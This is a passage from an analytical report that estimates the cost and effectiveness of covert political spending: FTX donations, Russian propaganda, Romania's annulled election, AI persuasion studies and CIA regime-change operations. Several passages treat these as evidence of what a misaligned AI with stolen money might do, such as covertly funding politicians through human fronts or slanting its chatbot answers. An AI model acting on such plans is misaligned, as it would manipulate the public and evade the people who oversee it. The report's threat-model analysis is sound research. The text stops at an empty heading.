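### What the donors got

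Salame acknowledged that his donations had got him meetings with leaders of the Senate and the House. Bankman-Fried testified before a House committee in 2021, and he assured Congress that FTX kept its customers' money safe. The donations may not explain his invitation, since a committee interested in cryptocurrency would want to hear from the head of such a large exchange anyway, and the straw donations began only that autumn.

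Prosecutors say the donors wanted to win over candidates who could pass laws favourable to FTX, including on how the government would oversee it. In their account of the scheme, the prosecutors do not mention any law or vote that the money secured, although they did not need one to prove their case.

FTX also collapsed before the politicians it helped elect in November 2022 could help it. They took office in January 2023, when the company was bankrupt and its founder was facing criminal charges. The crypto industry got its GENIUS Act in 2025, more than two years after the bankruptcy.

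The money did not reliably win elections either. Money tends to have more influence in primaries than in general elections, yet Carrick Flynn lost a congressional primary in Oregon in 2022 after a super PAC allied with Bankman-Fried spent heavily to support him. A close associate of Salame also lost a congressional primary that year. Salame gave the legal maximum in June, then illegally gave hundreds of thousands of dollars more. More than $200,000 of this went towards the campaign's debts after the primary.

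Bankman-Fried's most successful political payment was apparently a bribe in China. In early 2021 Chinese police froze two of Alameda's trading accounts, which held about $1 billion, and months of lawful and unlawful efforts failed to release them. Prosecutors say that he had about $40 million sent to government officials that November, that the accounts were unfrozen shortly afterwards, and that he then approved roughly another $100 million. They put the total at $150 million, or 15 percent of the money he recovered. He was never tried for the alleged bribery, because prosecutors decided against a second trial after convicting him of other crimes.

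If they are right, one decision by officials in a Chinese city may have cost more than a whole election cycle of American donations. But Bankman-Fried could check immediately whether the accounts were open, and he paid most of the money only after they were. A donor who wants a law usually has to pay years in advance, to politicians who may not be able to pass it.

### Recoveries and the courts

Prosecutors began writing to recipients in March 2023 to ask for the donations back. A year later, 251 candidates and committees had returned about $3.35 million to the government, and eight had returned another $281,000 to the bankruptcy estate. The total was less than 4 percent of $100 million. The average repayment to the government was about $13,300, which suggests that most of the biggest recipients had not paid. Oregon's Democrats were an exception, returning the full $500,000 in July 2023,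 according to Willamette Week (2023).

No jury has decided whether Bankman-Fried broke campaign finance law. The Bahamas said its extradition of him to the United States did not cover that charge, so prosecutors had to leave it out of the trial. The judge let them present the donations as evidence of his other crimes. In November 2023 jurors convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

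An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026. The court named political contributions among the things he had bought with customers' money, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). He has asked President Trump for a pardon. Without one, he will become eligible for release in 2044, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*.

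Singh and Salame both pleaded guilty to conspiring to break campaign finance law. Salame was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison for this and for helping to run an unlicensed money-transfer business. His wife, Michelle Bond, a crypto lobbyist who ran for the House as a Republican in 2022, is accused of taking illegal campaign money from FTX. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the charges (Konnath 2026, *FTX Exec's Wife Must Face Campaign Finance Charges*), and her trial is due next spring (Law360, *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial*).

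### Who kept the secret

The scheme supports the view that illicit money can enter politics unnoticed. It involved more than 300 illegal contributions. Several people at FTX knew about it and discussed the donations in a group chat, and Bankman-Fried kept a spreadsheet of whose name was on which donation. Yet nobody exposed the true source of the money while the company was solvent. If customers had not panicked over an unrelated leak, the public might never have learned of it. Similar schemes at companies that didn't collapse may have gone undetected.

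However, a little over a year is a short test, and The Oregonian came fairly close when it asked about the biggest donation the state party had ever received. Small gifts probably attract less attention, but a donor who wants real influence sometimes has to give large ones.

The executives' loyalty also depended on FTX's success. Salame's stake in the exchange was at one point worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper, so he had a lot to lose by talking. On 7 November 2022, when he saw that FTX might well go bankrupt, he withdrew more than $5 million from his own FTX account. Within a year both he and Singh had pleaded guilty, and Singh had testified against Bankman-Fried. The sceptics predict much the same behaviour when people on a payroll stop expecting to be paid.

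A misaligned AI with stolen cryptocurrency would have the money but not Bankman-Fried's other advantages. He was a famous billionaire whose company advertised during the Super Bowl, so a large donation from him or his colleagues did not look strange. He could also sign bank forms himself, while an AI would need a person to sign for it. Silvergate Bank would not open an account for customers' deposits unless FTX was licensed, but it later approved an account for a company with no real business after Bankman-Fried signed a form with false answers.

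An AI would also need people to attend the meetings. Politicians can't feel grateful to a donor they have never heard of, so a secret donor has to let somebody else take the credit. Salame's donations got him into meetings with congressional leaders, and Bankman-Fried had to rely on him to say the right things there. An AI would have to rely on its representatives too, but it could not offer them a stake in a $15 billion fortune that everyone believed was real.

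## Covert propaganda and its measured effect

Bankman-Fried's secret donations were useful to him only if politicians helped him in return. Covert propaganda instead targets the public directly and hides who is paying for it. The most famous case is Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online. To judge whether its budget shows that a small sum can sway a country, as people often claim, we need to know how much of it the agency spent targeting Americans and whether that spending changed how they voted in 2016.

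### What the agency spent

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to Vladimir Putin, funded the agency through his company, Concord. By September 2016 its monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, according to the indictment reproduced in the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry*. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the operation's chief accountant puts spending at about $12 million in 2016 (about $17 million today) and $12.2 million in 2017. It also gives a proposed budget of more than $35 million for January 2016 to June 2018. These figures are allegations, not court findings, but they come from itemised accounts that even include garbage disposal, so they are probably better than most estimates of secret spending.

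All of this money was for Project Lakhta, a larger operation that also targeted Ukraine, the European Union and Russians at home. The published totals don't separate out the American share. By July 2016, more than 80 of the agency's "hundreds" of employees worked on its American project. If the agency had 400 employees and costs were proportional to headcount, the American project would have cost about $2.4 million that year. The 400 is only an illustration, but the American project certainly cost less than $1.25 million a month.

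Facebook told investigators that the agency spent about $100,000 on advertisements over two years, a sum that the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* calls minor. About half of the purchases cost less than $3 each, and Americans saw only 44 percent of the advertisements before the election, according to Gizmodo. The agency relied much more on unpaid material, including 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. Most of its budget presumably went to staff and offices.

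The agency also paid some Americans to take part in political activities and stage rallies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, these Americans did not know they were dealing with Russians. After the election, the agency organised one New York rally for Trump and another against him on the same day. This is more evidence that a payer can hide behind a false identity when the job looks lawful. The secret lasted until well after the vote. In September 2017, one defendant allegedly wrote, "We had a slight crisis here at work ...".

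### How many people it reached and how many it persuaded

The agency's unpaid posts reached up to 126 million Americans on Facebook, according to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats. Even if all of Project Lakhta's spending in 2016 and 2017 had gone toward Americans, it would come to less than 20 cents per person reached. But the 126 million include people who scrolled past a single post.

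Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for an effect on 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from the accounts each person followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

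About 15 people, or 1 percent of the users, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were the least likely to need persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

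People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change their views or votes in any way the researchers could distinguish from chance. The best estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. This fits the field experiments on ordinary campaigning, which found almost no effect on votes in general elections.

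The interval allows for a small gain for Trump, but probably not a decisive one. Only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and a net 0.78 percent of them switched to Trump, about 0.16 percent of all voters would have switched, moving the margin by about a third of a point. To win, Clinton would have had to overturn a lead of at least 0.77 points, Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

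That calculation covers only Twitter, and the study has other limits. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, so people who had many of them in their feeds may have differed from the rest in ways that hid an effect. The researchers knew which posts were in a feed but not which ones the user read. The study also provides little evidence of what heavy exposure would do to most people, because so much of the exposure was concentrated in 15 users. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group, largely on Facebook and Instagram. Eady and colleagues did not study those platforms or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and released.

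Votes may be the wrong measure of the campaign's effect, because the agency's stated aim was to spread distrust of the candidates and of the political system. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, news coverage of the campaign helped Russia more than the posts did. But making people distrust an election is very different from controlling the government they elect.

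### Romania's annulled election

An alleged TikTok campaign in Romania's 2024 presidential election looked like better value for money until the election was annulled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate* reports that Călin Georgescu, whom few had expected to do well, came first in the first round on 24 November with 22.94 percent of the vote. He said he had spent nothing on his campaign. Ten days after the vote, the government declassified intelligence records which, according to RFE/RL, alleged that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted him. The records also described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that boosted his popularity. The Constitutional Court then annulled the whole election, citing the need for a fair and lawful vote (quoted in The Hacker News' *Romania Annuls Election Results*, 2024).

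The payments are better documented than any Russian role in them. Prosecutors identified the payer as Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer, and charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to VSquare. He denies wrongdoing, ChainCatcher reports. The declassified documents suggested that a "state actor" had coordinated the accounts, but the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* notes that they did not directly accuse Russia of trying to swing the election. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the annulment, argues that they contained no sign of foreign funding. It adds that 100 of the paid influencers used hashtags that did not mention Georgescu.

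Georgescu received roughly 2.1 million of about nine million votes. Dividing $381,000 by his total gives 18 cents a vote, compared with the $108 that Moldovans reportedly received. But this assumes that none of his voters would have chosen him without the payments. If the payments changed one in a hundred of his votes, each changed vote cost about $18, still well below the Moldovan figure. The true share is unknown, and the $381,000 leaves out the cost of the 25,000 accounts and the unpaid work of real supporters who spread his videos.

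The selection effect is also strong here, because Georgescu's surprising result led the authorities to look for an explanation. If someone had spent the same amount on a candidate who won 2 percent, the public might never have heard of it. Whoever paid for his success got very little political power, because his first place lasted less than two weeks and he could not stand when Romania reran the election in May 2025.

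### Whether AI makes persuasion cheaper

An AI could do the work of the agency's 80 or more American specialists for very little money, and it might be more persuasive than they were. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their ratings changed than those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

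| Persuader | Hourly pay before bonuses | Extra agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 |
| AI | | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics. The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but false claims worked about as well as true ones.

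Earlier experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland also found that AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Findings are mixed on whether tailoring messages to each person makes them much more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence. Donating an extra 21 pence from a bonus is a real action, but a much smaller one than changing a vote.

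These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor was there a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A buyer would therefore do best to pay for conversations shortly before a vote, when other campaigns are also competing for attention.

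### The cost per persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what AI persuasion would cost outside an experiment. They used older models, which turned out to be about as persuasive as a campaign video. In one experiment, both a chatbot and a video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and by about 5 points some five weeks later. The cost of each lasting convert is

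cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people who stay persuaded.

Each conversation with the chatbot cost about five cents in computing, far less than finding someone to talk to. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the computing. At a 5 percent conversion rate, that is $74 per convert. When they paid people through the survey company Prolific, the cost was $2.39 per conversation and $48 per convert. They estimated that video advertising costs $100 per convert, so the chatbot looks cheaper.

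In this comparison, Chen and colleagues assumed that the video advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They discounted the advertisement because people in the experiment had to watch it, and real viewers may ignore it. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14 percent. The table applies the same three rates to both methods.

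| Method | Keeps all of its effect | Keeps 14 percent | Keeps 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement, 5 cents a view | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $48 | $340 | $4,800 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users of Facebook and Instagram | $74 | $530 | $7,400 |

If the chatbot and the advertisement keep the same share of their effect, the advertisement is far cheaper. The chatbot may keep more, because somebody who replies to it is at least paying attention, but it would have to keep about 50 times as large a share to match the advertisement's price. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested may be more persuasive than the ones priced here, which would lower the chatbot's price. However, if the share of converts faded over ten months as steeply as agreement did in their study, the chatbot's price would rise from between $48 and $74 to roughly $125 to $190.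 Chen and colleagues measured opinions about policies, so none of these prices is for an actual vote.

### Paid participants and the public

The people in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys. Those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk that long with a stranger who had a political message. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Facebook and Instagram, offering $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages. Those who responded were also less willing to engage than participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

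At that response rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 converts. This would cost about $4 million and could matter in a close race, but many of the converts would live in places where the election was not close. The participants in these experiments also heard only one case before answering, while voters in a real campaign would hear from the other side, which could use the same AI.

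However, the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so it was not confined to one kind of person. Telling people that an AI wrote a message also does not seem to make it less persuasive. But everyone in the subgroups had agreed to take part.

The cost of finding an audience would matter much less to a misaligned AI that already ran a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start the conversations themselves. The AI could slant its answers without paying anyone. It would still risk exposure, since its developer could test it for bias and any user could publish what it wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the persuasive effect, so it is hard to say how much the AI could achieve before somebody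 noticed.

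## What covert regime change cost and how often it worked

Propaganda can at best help decide who wins an election, but some states have used secret money to replace a foreign government outright. This is a form of *covert action*, a state's attempt to change politics abroad while hiding its role. The United States did it often during the Cold War and has since declassified some of the budgets. Iran, Guatemala and Chile are among the best-documented cases.

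| Operation | Money | In October 2026 dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | $1 million budget | $12.7 million | Mossadeq fell |
| Guatemala, 1954 | slightly over $3 million | about $38 million | President Árbenz resigned |
| Chile, 1964 election | about $3 million | about $33 million | Washington's candidate won |
| Chile, 1970 election | $800,000 to $1 million | $7 million to $9 million | Salvador Allende, its opponent, came first |
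| Chile, September and October 1970 | less than $200,000 on promoting a coup, and a $250,000 fund that nobody spent | less than $1.7 million, and $2.2 million | Allende took office |
| Chile, 1970–73 | $7 million to $8 million | roughly $57 million to $65 million | the armed forces overthrew Allende |

The successful operations had small budgets. In today's money, the Guatemalan one cost about as much as the crypto industry spent on defeating one American senator in 2024. But these budgets cover little besides cash, and in all three countries many other factors favored the same outcome.

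### Iran: the plan and the crowd

The plan for Iran mostly failed. Its first part was a vote in parliament. According to the CIA's history, the Tehran station could spend a million rials a week (about $11,000 then, or $140,000 today) to buy the cooperation of deputies. MERIP recounts that prominent clerics were supposed to create a political crisis, after which the deputies whom the CIA had "purchased" would vote Mossadeq out. The clerics would not commit themselves, and in late July Mossadeq shut the parliament down, partly to thwart these deputies, so the vote could not take place.

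The second part was a military coup. General Zahedi had received at least $60,000 to win friends and influence important people. The CIA's history denies that anyone bribed army officers, though it is hard to see what else he would have spent it on. But in July the planners found that he had "virtually no military assets of his own", as Corrigan puts it, and they relied on the Shah's written orders to win officers over. The American ambassador warned that the army would not play a major part unless the Shah actively cooperated.

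The CIA spent almost three weeks persuading the Shah to cooperate. The delay gave the plotters more time to recruit officers but also made a leak more likely. One of the officers was indiscreet, and the coup failed on the night of 15 August. The Shah fled the country, and most of the Iranian plotters went into hiding.

Kermit Roosevelt, who led the CIA team, then improvised a campaign to publicise the Shah's opposition to Mossadeq. On 19 August crowds forced Mossadeq from office. The CIA's history calls the demonstrations "partially spontaneous", and historians still disagree about how much of the turnout was due to American money.

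Some evidence suggests that American money helped pay for the crowds. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published an uncensored, apparently British memorandum written two weeks after the coup. It cites reports from 10 August that the American embassy had secretly given "large sums of money" to influential people, including Ayatollah Behbahani, and names him as an organiser of the demonstrations. Two CIA participants independently said they had given a go-between $10,000 (about $127,000 today) for another cleric, Ayatollah Kashani, to organise crowds. Neither knew whether Kashani received it. One eyewitness claimed that so much American money was spent on the crowds that the dollar fell from 128 rials to less than 80.

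This evidence is inconclusive. The reports about Behbahani predate the first coup attempt, so that money was presumably not meant for the demonstrations Roosevelt improvised a week later, although some of it may have been left over. The dollar may have fallen because traders expected the new government to bring American aid and revive oil exports. Kashani also had his own reasons to act, having fallen out with Mossadeq, his former ally. Darioush Bayandor argues in a 2010 book that leading clerics acted essentially on their own. Most plausibly, money helped start demonstrations that many people joined for other reasons.

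Mossadeq's position had also weakened for reasons unrelated to the million dollars. Oil had once provided about a third of the government's revenue and nearly two-thirds of its foreign exchange. During his dispute with Britain over control of the industry, exports fell from 31 million tons in 1950 to 14,000 tons in 1952, according to Corrigan. The State Department expected his successor to face the same problem. It approved of the coup only on condition that the United States was ready to give the new government immediate aid, estimated at $60 million in the first year (about $760 million today), or sixty times the coup's budget.

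### Guatemala: recruiting officers and frightening them

The operation against President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala cost slightly more than its budget of about $3 million, according to the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Paper*, a summary the CIA prepared for the White House in July 1954. Árbenz worked closely with communists, and his government had expropriated land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. The plan against him combined an invasion from Honduras under Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel, with a secret radio station and attempts to win over Guatemalan officers and politicians.

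The CIA pretended to represent a group of anti-communist American businessmen, which it had invented, when it dealt with Castillo Armas. It thought the leaders of neighbouring countries might have guessed the truth, but they were also involved and had reason to keep quiet.

Only about 400 men crossed the border in June, some 80 of them trained by the CIA in guerrilla warfare. They had little hope of defeating the Guatemalan army if it chose to fight. According to a CIA memorandum of 1 June, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, the army had to move against Árbenz. The main question was how to persuade the right officers.

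The agency already had a man in Guatemala City working on this. He signed himself Graham Page and operated separately from the CIA station so that his exposure would not compromise the embassy. By June he had recruited an officer with a personal following among senior commanders. The officer vouched for one colonel as fully committed and was thinking about how to win over another.

Page increasingly doubted that he could recruit many more officers. Several senior officers detested Castillo Armas and regarded his expedition as a foreign invasion, so any link with him would probably make them more determined to defend the government. Even the officer Page had recruited insisted on telling Castillo Armas nothing. On 30 May the Guatemalan government also wiped out one of the CIA's main networks in the country.

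Page concluded that the threat of US intervention was the "sole lever" that might move the remaining officers. If they were certain that the United States would otherwise act, they could prevent it by overthrowing Árbenz and taking power themselves. Page made this forecast more than two weeks before the invasion, and it seems to have been a good one. Árbenz resigned on 27 June, after his commanders abandoned him. The historian Piero Gleijeses, who interviewed many of the people involved, concluded that the officers feared that defeating Castillo Armas would lead the Americans to invade.

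On this account, the $3 million paid for a small invasion that made a much larger one seem likely. American ships and aircraft reinforced that impression by flying and sailing reconnaissance missions, while diplomats worked against Árbenz through the Organization of American States. The budget did not include the cost of the armed forces that could have carried out a larger invasion.

About thirty revolts had failed in Guatemala over the previous ten years, so Castillo Armas would probably have failed too without American help. This suggests that American involvement mattered, but not that the payments did. A misaligned AI might be able to match the budget, but would find it much harder to make a general fear an invasion by the US Marines.

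### Chile: backing winners

In Chile, a stable democracy, the CIA began with elections. It spent about $3 million on the presidential election of 1964, according to the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a Senate staff report based on CIA records and testimony. The agency financed more than half the campaign of the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei without telling him. It also subsidised a candidate to his right, so that Frei would look like a moderate under attack from both sides. One CIA-funded propaganda group produced twenty radio spots a day and soon distributed 3,000 posters a day. The propaganda relied heavily on images of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads.

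Frei won 57 percent of the vote and defeated Allende, a socialist. A CIA study concluded that American help had turned a plurality into a majority. Even if this is right, Frei would have come first without the help, and Congress had confirmed the first-place candidate in the previous election. The conservative parties had also switched their support to Frei months earlier, because a by-election had suggested that Allende might win. The $3 million may therefore have increased Frei's margin without changing who became president.

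The agency's later successes in Chile look better than they were for a similar reason. In 1969 it spent $200,000 on a congressional election, and ten of the twelve candidates it supported won. But the Christian Democrats' share of the vote fell to 31 percent, from 43 percent four years earlier. A high success rate among hand-picked candidates is weak evidence of which party is winning nationally, as the American super PACs' results also suggest.

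Other payments bought little. The CIA dealt with a cabinet-level official during Frei's presidency, "with scant result". It also supported an organisation among Santiago's poor, but ended the project after the group's leader would not risk its independence by using it to deliver votes on a large scale. Nor could the agency find enough credible union leaders to compete with the communists.

### Trying to stop Allende in 1970

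Allende ran again in 1970. The CIA spent $800,000 to $1 million on propaganda and other efforts against him but did not directly fund either of his opponents. American companies gave the conservative Jorge Alessandri and his allies about $700,000, half of it from the telephone company ITT. The CIA advised ITT on how to pass the money. The CIA estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000, with the Soviet Union adding an unknown amount. Allende came first with 36.3 percent of the vote to Alessandri's 34.9 percent.

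Since nobody had a majority, Congress had to choose between the top two on 24 October. In June the American ambassador had proposed a $500,000 fund to influence this vote. On 14 September the 40 Committee, the group of senior officials that approved major covert actions, authorised $250,000. Under the plan, Congress would elect Alessandri, who would immediately resign so that Frei could stand in a new election. Officials discussed using the money only to bribe congressmen, soon decided that this was unworkable, and never spent any of it. Frei refused to interfere with the constitutional process in any case.

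Congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35. About 60 members would have had to change sides to reverse that result, and the fund came to about $4,200 for each of them ($36,000 today). That is well below what American congressmen were paid in the FBI's Abscam sting. Washington could easily have paid more, but recruiting 60 members in under six weeks without anybody reporting it would have been much harder. At the acceptance and reporting rates in Abscam, the formula used earlier puts the chance of doing so at about one in 3,000 at most. The vote might have been closer if Frei had backed the plan, but mainly because of his backing rather than the money.

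Meanwhile, President Nixon had ordered the CIA to organise a military coup without telling the ambassador or the State Department. Between 5 and 20 October the agency made 21 contacts with senior military and police officers and promised strong American support to those who favoured a coup. It gave one group three weapons and some tear gas, and later got them back, apparently unused.

Every group of plotters planned to begin by abducting General René Schneider, the army's commander, who insisted on respecting the constitution. On 22 October one group tried to abduct him and shot him when he resisted. He died, the plotting collapsed, and Congress confirmed Allende on schedule. The CIA had withdrawn its support for that group's plan about a week before the attempt. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the agency still paid the killers $35,000 in "hush money" (about $300,000 today)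 to help them flee, then withheld the records from the senators who investigated.

### Chile from 1970 to 1973

Once Allende was in office, the CIA paid his opponents. The Senate report gives the CIA's spending in these years as $8 million in one place and about $7 million in another. The money bought more than either figure suggests, because the agency could exchange dollars on the black market, often at five times the official rate.

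More than half of the money the 40 Committee approved went to opposition parties. The CIA also spent about $1.5 million on El Mercurio, Chile's largest newspaper. In its own documents, the CIA credited the paper with helping to create the conditions for the coup of 11 September 1973, although it had an obvious reason to judge its own projects favorably.

The payments helped keep an opposition going, but they did not lead to Allende's lawful removal. In the congressional elections of March 1973, his opponents failed to win the two-thirds majority in the Senate that might have let them impeach him.

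The CIA also had trouble controlling where its money went. Its rules barred support for strikers, but one business group it funded gave them $2,800 anyway. The agency rebuked the group but paid it again the following month.

Economic pressure involved much larger sums. American bilateral aid to Chile fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. Short-term credit from American banks fell from around $300 million under Frei to around $30 million in 1972, a drop more than thirty times what the CIA spent on covert action in those years. US policy caused only part of that drop, since Chile's economic troubles would have worried lenders anyway. By late 1972 nearly a third of the diesel trucks at one of the main copper mines were idle because they lacked spare parts or tyres. Strikes in mining and transport, which had their own Chilean organisers, made the economic problems worse.

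The Church Committee found no evidence of direct US involvement in the 1973 coup. CIA informants reported on the successful plotters from July, and the agency had regular contact with Chilean officers. Officers who knew that Washington had wanted a coup in 1970 could expect it to welcome another, even if it paid them nothing.

The committee's finding is somewhat uncertain because the White House and the CIA withheld important records. But the known payments aren't enough to prove that American money caused the coup. In their last estimate before the coup, even American analysts saw only a small chance that the military would remove Allende.

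The CIA had subsidised the Christian Democratic and National parties so that they could survive under Allende, but the generals who overthrew him suspended both parties and put off elections indefinitely.

### Sixty-four attempts

Three countries, two of them famous successes, are too few to show how often covert regime change works. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 covert American attempts between 1947 and 1989, of which 25, or about 39 percent, replaced the regime they targeted.

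She defines regime change as an operation to replace a foreign state's effective political leadership, whether by removing a few people at the top or by changing its institutions. An attempt is covert if the United States meant to hide its role. Her definition includes secret support for a party in an election as well as coups and aid to rebels. She counts an attempt as a success if the side Washington backed comes to power, even if the new government later collapses or ignores American wishes, so the 39 percent success rate does not measure institutional capture.

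The method made a large difference. O'Rourke published an earlier version of her count, with 66 covert attempts, in The Washington Post in 2016.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring coups | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Supporting militant groups | 36 | 5 | 14% |

Some of the parties that Washington secretly funded, such as Italy's Christian Democrats, were already strong, so a success rate of three in four doesn't show that the money worked that often. Coups also depend on finding officers willing to act, and an intelligence service may not sponsor one until it has found them. Militant groups may have done so badly partly because Washington turned to them when it had no better option.

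The targets also differed so much that an average across them is a poor forecast for any one country. The governments that fell included those of Iran and Guatemala, where the United States had considerable influence and the Soviet Union had no troops. Early attempts to overthrow communist governments in Eastern Europe, such as Albania's, failed. The attempts against Fidel Castro also failed, even though Cuba was close to the United States and many Cuban exiles were willing to fight.

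Counting a long campaign is also partly a matter of judgement. If Chile from 1964 to 1973 is a single case, it looks like a success, since Allende was out of power at the end. If each operation counts separately, Frei's victory is a success, while the 1970 election campaign, the plan for Congress and the first coup plot are failures. The 1973 coup is doubtful because evidence of direct involvement is missing.

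O'Rourke also lists six overt attempts, in which the United States acted openly, but six are too few for a useful comparison with the covert ones. Changing the outcome of one attempt would shift their success rate by 17 percentage points. If three had succeeded, for example, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 88 percent.

Presidents chose between secrecy and open force partly according to the target. They could invade small countries such as Grenada and Panama at modest risk, whereas an invasion of Eastern Europe might have started a war with the Soviet Union. A higher success rate for overt attempts could simply mean that their targets were easier.

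Any such list depends on what governments have released. Details of the deputies the CIA "purchased" in Iran became public only in 2000, almost half a century after the coup. President Ford acknowledged covert American involvement in Chile much sooner, in September 1974, but four other Church Committee case studies are still secret. The selection effect therefore applies to this list too, and probably makes the success rate look too high.

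### How much of the result the money can claim

A success rate includes governments that would have fallen anyway. Suppose an operation costs *C* on average, a share *s* of the targets fall, and a share *b* of them would have fallen in the same period without it. The cost of each government that the operations actually brought down is then

C ÷ (s − b).

This illustration uses the Guatemalan $38 million as *C* and O'Rourke's 39 percent as *s*. If none of the governments would have fallen anyway, each overthrow cost about $97 million. The cost rises to $200 million if one in five would have fallen anyway, and to about $420 million if three in ten would have. The true value of *b* is unknown. Mossadeq had lost his oil revenue and several of his allies before the coup, so his government may have been unusually likely to fall, while other targets were much more secure.

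Even these higher prices overstate what the cash achieved by itself, because the United States also used the Shah's authority to win over officers in Iran and the threat of invasion in Guatemala. Larger payments would not necessarily have replaced either. Page already had funding when he concluded that more officers would switch sides only out of fear.

Chile's 1970 election is a closer test of what money can do without those advantages, because the campaign relied mainly on propaganda and took place before the economic squeeze. The CIA and American companies spent $1.5 million to $1.7 million trying to stop Allende, or roughly $13 million to $15 million today. He finished first by 1.4 percentage points, a margin so small that a somewhat larger sum might have changed the result. But a misaligned AI with a few tens of millions of dollars and no powerful allies would be in a position much more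 like the CIA's in that campaign than in Guatemala.

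## Paying military officers to defect or stand aside

The CIA's man in Guatemala concluded that most officers there would act only if they feared an American invasion. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which Davidson cited on how soldiers choose sides, offers a general reason why private payments might have so little effect. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, which is usually the side most other officers join, so his choice depends mainly on what he expects them to do.

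Singh did much of his research in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers he interviewed there said their political views had little to do with which side they took. They had good reason to be careful, because it is hard to tell during a coup who will win and very dangerous to guess wrong, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out.

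Beliefs can therefore matter more than weapons. The hardliners who tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in 1991 had much stronger forces than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters spread the story that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their own men would obey, and called off an attack on the parliament. Singh also finds that generals' coups succeed more often than those of junior officers, because a general can more easily convince his colleagues that the outcome is already settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

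### When a bribe changes an officer's mind

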